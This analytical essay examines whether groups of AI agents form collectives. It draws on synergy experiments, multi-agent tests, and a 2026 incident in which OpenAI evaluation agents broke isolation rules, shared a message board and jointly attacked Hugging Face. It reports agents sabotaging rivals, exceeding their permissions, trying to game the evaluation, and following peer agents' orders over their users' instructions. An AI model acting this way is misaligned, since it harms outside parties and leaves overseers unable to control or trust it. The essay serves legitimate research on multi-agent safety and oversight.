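Two copies of a railway timetable give redundant information, because either would do. Information is unique if only one source has it, and synergistic if it is available only from the sources together. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch on each floor, and is on when the switches are in opposite positions and off otherwise. We can't tell from one switch whether the light is on, but we can from both. Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information, so synergy is a way to distinguish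 integrated parts from parts that are merely alike.

Riedl looked for it in three ways. One was to take each of the 45 pairs of agents in a group, calculate how much synergistic information their present guesses give about their next ones, and use the median. Another was to compare the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error (its total minus the target), and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. Suppose the present error gives 0.5 bits of information about the next one. If each of the ten agents alone gives 0.03 bits, S is 0.2, so the total predicts better than the members do separately. If the agents are near copies and each gives 0.1 bits, S is −0.5, because the same information is counted ten times. The last test measured how well three agents together predict the next error, and whether they do better than the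 best pair among them.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition had only the rules. In the persona condition, each also had a name, an occupation, a personality and values. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
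|---|---|---|---|
| Is S typically above zero? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with the weakest evidence |
| Do sets of three predict the next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they beat their best pair? | Slightly | No | No |
| Do agents take lasting roles? | Least | More | Most |

Riedl concluded that instructions alone can turn a collection of agents into a collective. The last two columns differ sharply, though only one instruction separates them. But that instruction mostly added alignment. Three agents together predicted no more than the best two, which suggests that all three were following the same feedback in a similar way.

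The evidence for synergy is also weak in any one group. When Riedl compared S in each group with scores from shuffled data, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed a test that about 5 per cent should pass by chance. The evidence is overwhelming only when hundreds of groups are pooled, so it shows an average tendency. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, although groups with both more synergy and more redundancy tended to do better. The experiment gave similar results with three other models, but a fourth, the smaller Llama 8B, mostly kept swinging back and forth.

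### A design that would separate likeness from integration

All ten agents in Riedl's game get the same feedback, so similar agents could change their guesses together even if they had no effect on one another. To account for this, Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, and others shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the rest.

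A more direct test would be to run some groups normally and give others feedback recorded from an earlier game. Agents in the second kind of group would all still receive the same "too high" or "too low", but their guesses would not affect it. If these groups scored as high as the normal ones, the agents' similarity and the shared feedback would explain the scores. Only a higher score in the normal groups would be evidence of integration.

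The researchers could then replace one agent mid-game with one that always guesses far too high. The other members of an integrated group should compensate, but agents given recorded feedback couldn't. Groups of models from different companies would be a useful further check, because their members share fewer habits.

Even a group that passed all these tests might not have a will, because the experimenter sets the goal in Riedl's game. To look for a will, researchers would have to give the members different goals and see whether something at the group level decides between those goals.

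### When peers work badly together

Groups of agents often fail to integrate when the work most requires it. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Using the company's Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 on about a quarter of the computing budget. But roughly half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents hadn't been told to look. In the places both had searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The agents with the forum divided some of the labour by building their own tools and specialising, but none depended on another's results.

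Building a game together does create such dependence. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents try it for 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Older models kept making changes that clashed and then abandoning them. Some newer ones avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files. In some groups, Anthropic made one agent the chief executive and instructed the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, so naming a controller evidently doesn't create control in Turchin's sense.

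Groups can also do worse than a single member would with all the group's facts. In another experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four supported the worse option, while facts known to only one agent supported the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. In Riedl's terms, the agents used the redundant information and wasted the unique information.

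Zomer and De Domenico (2026), in *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, found a similar weakness when they had language models and simple particles that follow fixed rules search for the best point in a mathematical landscape. Single language models made better decisions than single particles, but groups of language models tended to agree too early on a poor answer. Changing which agents could communicate with each other reduced the problem but usually slowed the search. According to De Domenico's newsletter, *Complexity Thoughts*, groups found the best point more reliably than isolated agents only if the network kept enough diversity.

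The other test used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. Whole districts can become segregated although nobody wanted that, and this kind of segregation, like a traffic jam, has no goal behind it. Language models produced different patterns from the particles when they interacted locally and favoured their own kind.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

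One of Anthropic's experiments gave the agents conflicting goals. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours. The agents soon decided that someone was sabotaging them and fought back. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

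Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In several of these runs the agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run best. The losers accepted the result and gave up what their users had told them to do.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a collective will. The agents settled which of three goals would prevail through a tournament they had set up themselves, and two of them stopped pursuing their original goals. Being alike probably made it easier for the agents to agree on a tournament, but it couldn't determine the winner, because they had different orders.

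However, the tournament wasn't entirely neutral. In one run, the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem fair to the others but still favour Rust. To the extent that it succeeded, the result reflected that agent's private goal. Also, the losers only had to stop working, which is much easier than carrying out a joint plan.

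## The AI agents' message board of July 2026

The group that formed among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most fully recorded case of an unplanned collective. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of difficult computer-security tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them broke the rules of their evaluation by sharing a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

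Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents. They warn that the agents they used made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents on the board coordinated.

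### How the agents organised themselves

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. That first agent apparently didn't realise it had started the board, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

The agents soon developed rules for sharing things. An "owner" was in charge of a file or a piece of work. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to tell others to stop. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. When the file vanished and B didn't answer, agent D wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. After recalling how another agent had handled a similar emergency, D announced a countdown, and when nobody vetoed, it put back a copy. B later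 returned and thanked D.

Vetoes also worked sometimes. One agent wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as improper contact with a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that some agents were blocking a queue and had ignored requests to pause.

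New conventions spread through repeated invention and copying. One agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own mailbox, which other agents used. Later, an agent looked at another's mailbox and copied it. The repeated invention suggests that similar agents with the same problem will find the same solution. The copying is better evidence of a group, because one agent's habit changed what another did.

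### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget joined the board. The founder gave it a file of notes, and this successor began to direct other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.

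However, other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack, and the successor was not a commander. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the agents with people who improvise ways to communicate after a disaster. In both cases, some members start to direct others without being appointed. Simon finds temporary delegation on the board but no stable ranks, enforceable commands or control over resources.

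Some agents not only accepted work but risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. The successor often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. The agent KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had already spoiled its own chances, that the results could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A was reluctant but seems to have gone ahead.

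Many volunteers sacrificed less than it might seem, because they were near the end of their budgets or thought they could no longer pass. Others put their own tasks first. One agent came up with a kind of experiment but cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

The effort was also pointless, because most of the agents already had answers that would have earned full marks. They believed that the evaluation would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Simon concludes that a collective's success at coordinating, holding accurate beliefs or respecting limits is no evidence of success at the other two.

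### Rules that came back as reasons

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that agents first used words such as HOLD because they saw others using them, and that each use strengthened the convention. Agents that arrived later found it already in place and treated it as a reason to act or to wait. Grinbaum calls this loop self-transcendence, meaning that members together produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. This claim is more careful than Gizmodo's, which was that the agents had stopped acting as individuals and formed a "hive mind".

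Groups of language models in laboratories had already produced conventions that nobody chose. Grinbaum sees the authority that conventions acquired on the message board as new. The agent KAM1196A gave obedience to the collective as a reason for risking its own task, and another agent could hold it to that commitment.

Grinbaum calls the resulting order "the Board", to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. Nobody set it up, and it outlasted particular agents. Agents had different roles in it, and its rules changed what they did. But Grinbaum doesn't consider it a group agent like a corporation, because its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and there was no way to hold it responsible. Grinbaum compares it with queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them.

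That comparison may understate the Board's influence. A queue makes a shopper wait but doesn't change what she wants to buy, whereas some agents stopped working on their own tasks. One noted in its reasoning that it had drifted from its original task into work for the swarm. Others always kept their own tasks in mind. The Board therefore seems to have determined the goals of some agents some of the time. That is more influence than a market has, but less than a bee swarm, which takes every bee to the same tree.

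### Similar models with a shared obstacle

A simpler explanation starts from what the agents had in common. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one research model, and most of those on the board were stuck. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with unsolved tasks had good reason to use the board, which let them keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool their computing power.

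The agents' reasons also suggest this. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and each agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the evaluation would mark its answers | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain tools or access that agents could share | 66 |
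| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To get the program in its task restarted or replaced | 25 |
| To help peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of them wanted information that could help them pass, and only about a fifth mentioned helping anyone else. AI agents sorted these reasons, though, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the results carefully.

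Training probably made cooperation more likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced this. This helps explain why the collective was so easy to restart. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted an earlier board, which erased all its messages, and agents created a new board within days. Because the group's records were gone, whatever survived was mostly in the model.

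Other agents behave similarly when they get stuck. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that listing a shared board in one line of a configuration file was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another. This suggests that agents went to the board for help rather than company.

Simon describes a second case in which, starting in May, other OpenAI agents exchanged answers on a neglected German programming wiki. They left about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. OpenAI developed both sets of agents, so the wiki is weak evidence that AI agents in general behave this way. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that seeing many agents on one board doesn't show how they came to converge on it.

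Need is a better explanation for why agents used the board than for why some made sacrifices for others. *Liquid intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses several explanations for the sacrifices. It argues that plain altruism is unconvincing because the agents showed so little of it towards the people running the company. Another possibility is that copies of one model cooperate because each expects the rest to reason as it does. The post argues for a third explanation, which it describes as unproven. Companies train models rather than agents, so an agent never learns a firm boundary between itself and others and may absorb another agent's text into its own work. If this is right, the collective was closer to one fragmented agent than to a society.

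Others doubt that the agents' written reasoning explains anything. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport points to studies in which language models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they reached their answers. Newport also suspects that talk of swarms and sacrifice comes from science fiction in the training data. The essay at first treated the swarm as a way for one program to divide its work, but Newport later corrected this, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of programs independently.

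The essayist Venkatesh Rao suggests a position in between. In a story by Isaac Asimov, the robot Cutie runs a power station perfectly, guided by the false belief that it serves a divine Master. Talk of "the collective" could likewise have guided the agents while describing them falsely, at least at first.

The end of the episode can also be explained without a collective will. Activity peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The attack had also produced little that would help any agent pass, and activity fell sharply. One would expect this decline from agents that cooperated while it seemed useful, but it is weak evidence against a collective will, since few organisations could carry on normally after losing so many members and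 leaders in one night.

### Tribes and swarms

Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, each member responds to its neighbours, as a starling does in a flock. A tribe also has a culture, which Morris thinks humans developed in three stages. Our ancestors first imitated their peers, which produced norms. Then they copied people with prestige, which produced shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices. Finally, they tried to preserve traditions, which produced institutions.

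Morris finds all three on the board, in commands such as HOLD, in the agents that risked their own tasks, and in practices that gave the group continuity. One such practice was signing messages, which began after an agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published the codes needed to check their signatures, and agents sent 429 signed messages. Another wave of agents found the board after 13 July and began signing their messages too.

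This describes the board better than "swarm" does, because D followed a precedent when it restored the missing file, which starlings don't do. But Morris goes too far in saying that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, since they may have used the word "collective" without any such awareness. The institution was also still very small, since only 429 messages, fewer than one in a hundred, were signed.

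The agents also had a weakness that Morris attributes to swarms: a few bad members can lead all the rest astray. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm. It went ahead after another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, whereas a human tribe would normally care who was giving the order.

### Four tests on one record

Control in Turchin's sense depends on a representation of the members. The board held such a representation, because agents could read there who owned a file and who had asked for a pause, and many waited as a result. The return of the missing file resembles active control in Joslyn's sense, since the team corrected a disturbance by following a rule that could have been different. Small teams like this one pass the test, but we can't tell from the record whether all 1,200 agents together do. Nobody could enforce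 a HOLD, and the coordinators stopped at the same time as so many other agents that we can't tell whether new coordinators would have replaced them.

List and Pettit ask whether a group forms consistent judgements and acts on them. Agents did correct one another. When one predicted the time of their machines' next restart, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. The widespread false belief about marking doesn't count against the group, because a person with false beliefs is still an agent. But the board as a whole fails the test, because no procedure made any judgement the judgement of the whole board. Although hundreds of agents joined the attack, a few called it unethical and left, and each of them was free to do so. Simon therefore recommends describing the collective as a range of responses instead of a single actor.

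The evidence for commitment is more mixed. When KAM1196A wanted to delay, another agent demanded that it keep its promise, much as Gilbert's walker can complain when a companion turns off without a word. Some agents that had raised false alarms apologised to the board, which resembles the self-criticism that Rovane looks for. These are good signs of commitment within pairs and teams, provided that the agents' words were connected to their motives. There is little sign that all 1,200 agents ever committed themselves to anything. An agent that joined in to learn was free to leave when it had learned enough.

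The predictive test is the hardest to apply. If we treat the board as one agent that wanted passing marks on impossible tasks, we can predict quite a lot. We would expect it to move hundreds of members to a promising project within hours, and it did. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, most of them quickly. A reader of Newport's essay also predicted that the agents would have done far less without their false belief about marking.

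However, 533 similar agents that each wanted to pass and read the same messages might have done the same. The risky experiments are more informative. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment loses 0.02 of a pass and gains one. A single agent that wanted as many passes as possible would run it, but a member that cared only about its own pass would not. Some members did run such experiments, so pure self-interest can't explain everything. But separate agents that each cared about the total would also run them. To tell those agents from a single one, we would have to look at how well the members' choices fitted together, and on the board they often clashed.

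Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal whether a group of language models acts as one agent, and what goal it seems to pursue. The method requires interventions, such as changing what one task is worth and seeing whether agents with other tasks respond. The record covers only one course of events, and OpenAI has shut down the model that drove the agents. It is therefore still undecided whether the board was a single agent by the predictive test.

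### Testing groups as well as models

Testing agents one at a time can easily miss a rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in a thousand would post a request for help on a channel that nobody gave it. A tester who runs the model 64 times has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing this. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would do it, and one may be enough to start a message board.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, ran into this difficulty when they reproduced parts of the incident with publicly available models. They ran each scenario 64 times and found that asking other agents for help was the hardest behaviour to bring out. It became much more common when they told the model that it had been trained to collaborate. In another scenario, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents 2 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the newer GLM 5.3. Slocum and colleagues object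 that current tests check for one kind of bad behaviour in one run, whereas the incident combined several kinds over thousands of runs. Their own scenarios placed one real agent among simulated ones, so the results show how a member might behave but not what a large group would do.

Good behaviour by each member may not be enough either. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. Bariach and Law conclude that developers also have to shape the conditions under which agents meet. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to expand its tests of how agents interact.

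Other researchers want such groups to work better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as both a security failure and days of coordinated work, and asks what similar agents could do with a problem worth solving. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to a system more capable than large human organisations. Developers who want a reliable collective will be tempted to add what the board lacked, such as a settled membership and a procedure for resolving disagreements, which help make companies and courts good candidates for group agents. A planned collective may therefore come much closer to having a will than the unplanned one did.

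### Blaming the collective

Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels plan a forbidden descent to earth. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him to bear the punishment alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum found no such oath on the message board. The group grew out of thousands of small acts, but people who tell its story tend to give it a founding moment, a leader and a single purpose. They could easily read these into the founder's request for help or its successor's assignments.

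Such a story makes the incident easier to understand, but it can put the blame in the wrong place. Grinbaum worries that a phrase like "rogue AI collective" leads readers to blame the collective and draws attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Newport says more bluntly that companies that run such systems without supervision are at fault for the damage. The dispute over human groups is similar. Fourie notes that some philosophers allow groups only "aggregated" agency, the sum of their members' agency. On that view, blaming a group can never replace blaming particular members. Blaming the members may not help in this case, because it is doubtful that AI agents can bear blame at all.

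List's conditions for responsibility give little support for blaming the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong, but the group had no way to turn that judgement into a decision that bound the rest. It also had no lasting body that a court could fine or reform.

OpenAI reports that several human decisions mattered. The company gave agents tasks that no model had ever solved and let them work for a very long time. It didn't monitor the agents' reasoning during this evaluation, although it believes its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the trouble in early July didn't understand what this meant. Later tests suggested that using the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products could have made such behaviour more than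 a hundred times rarer.
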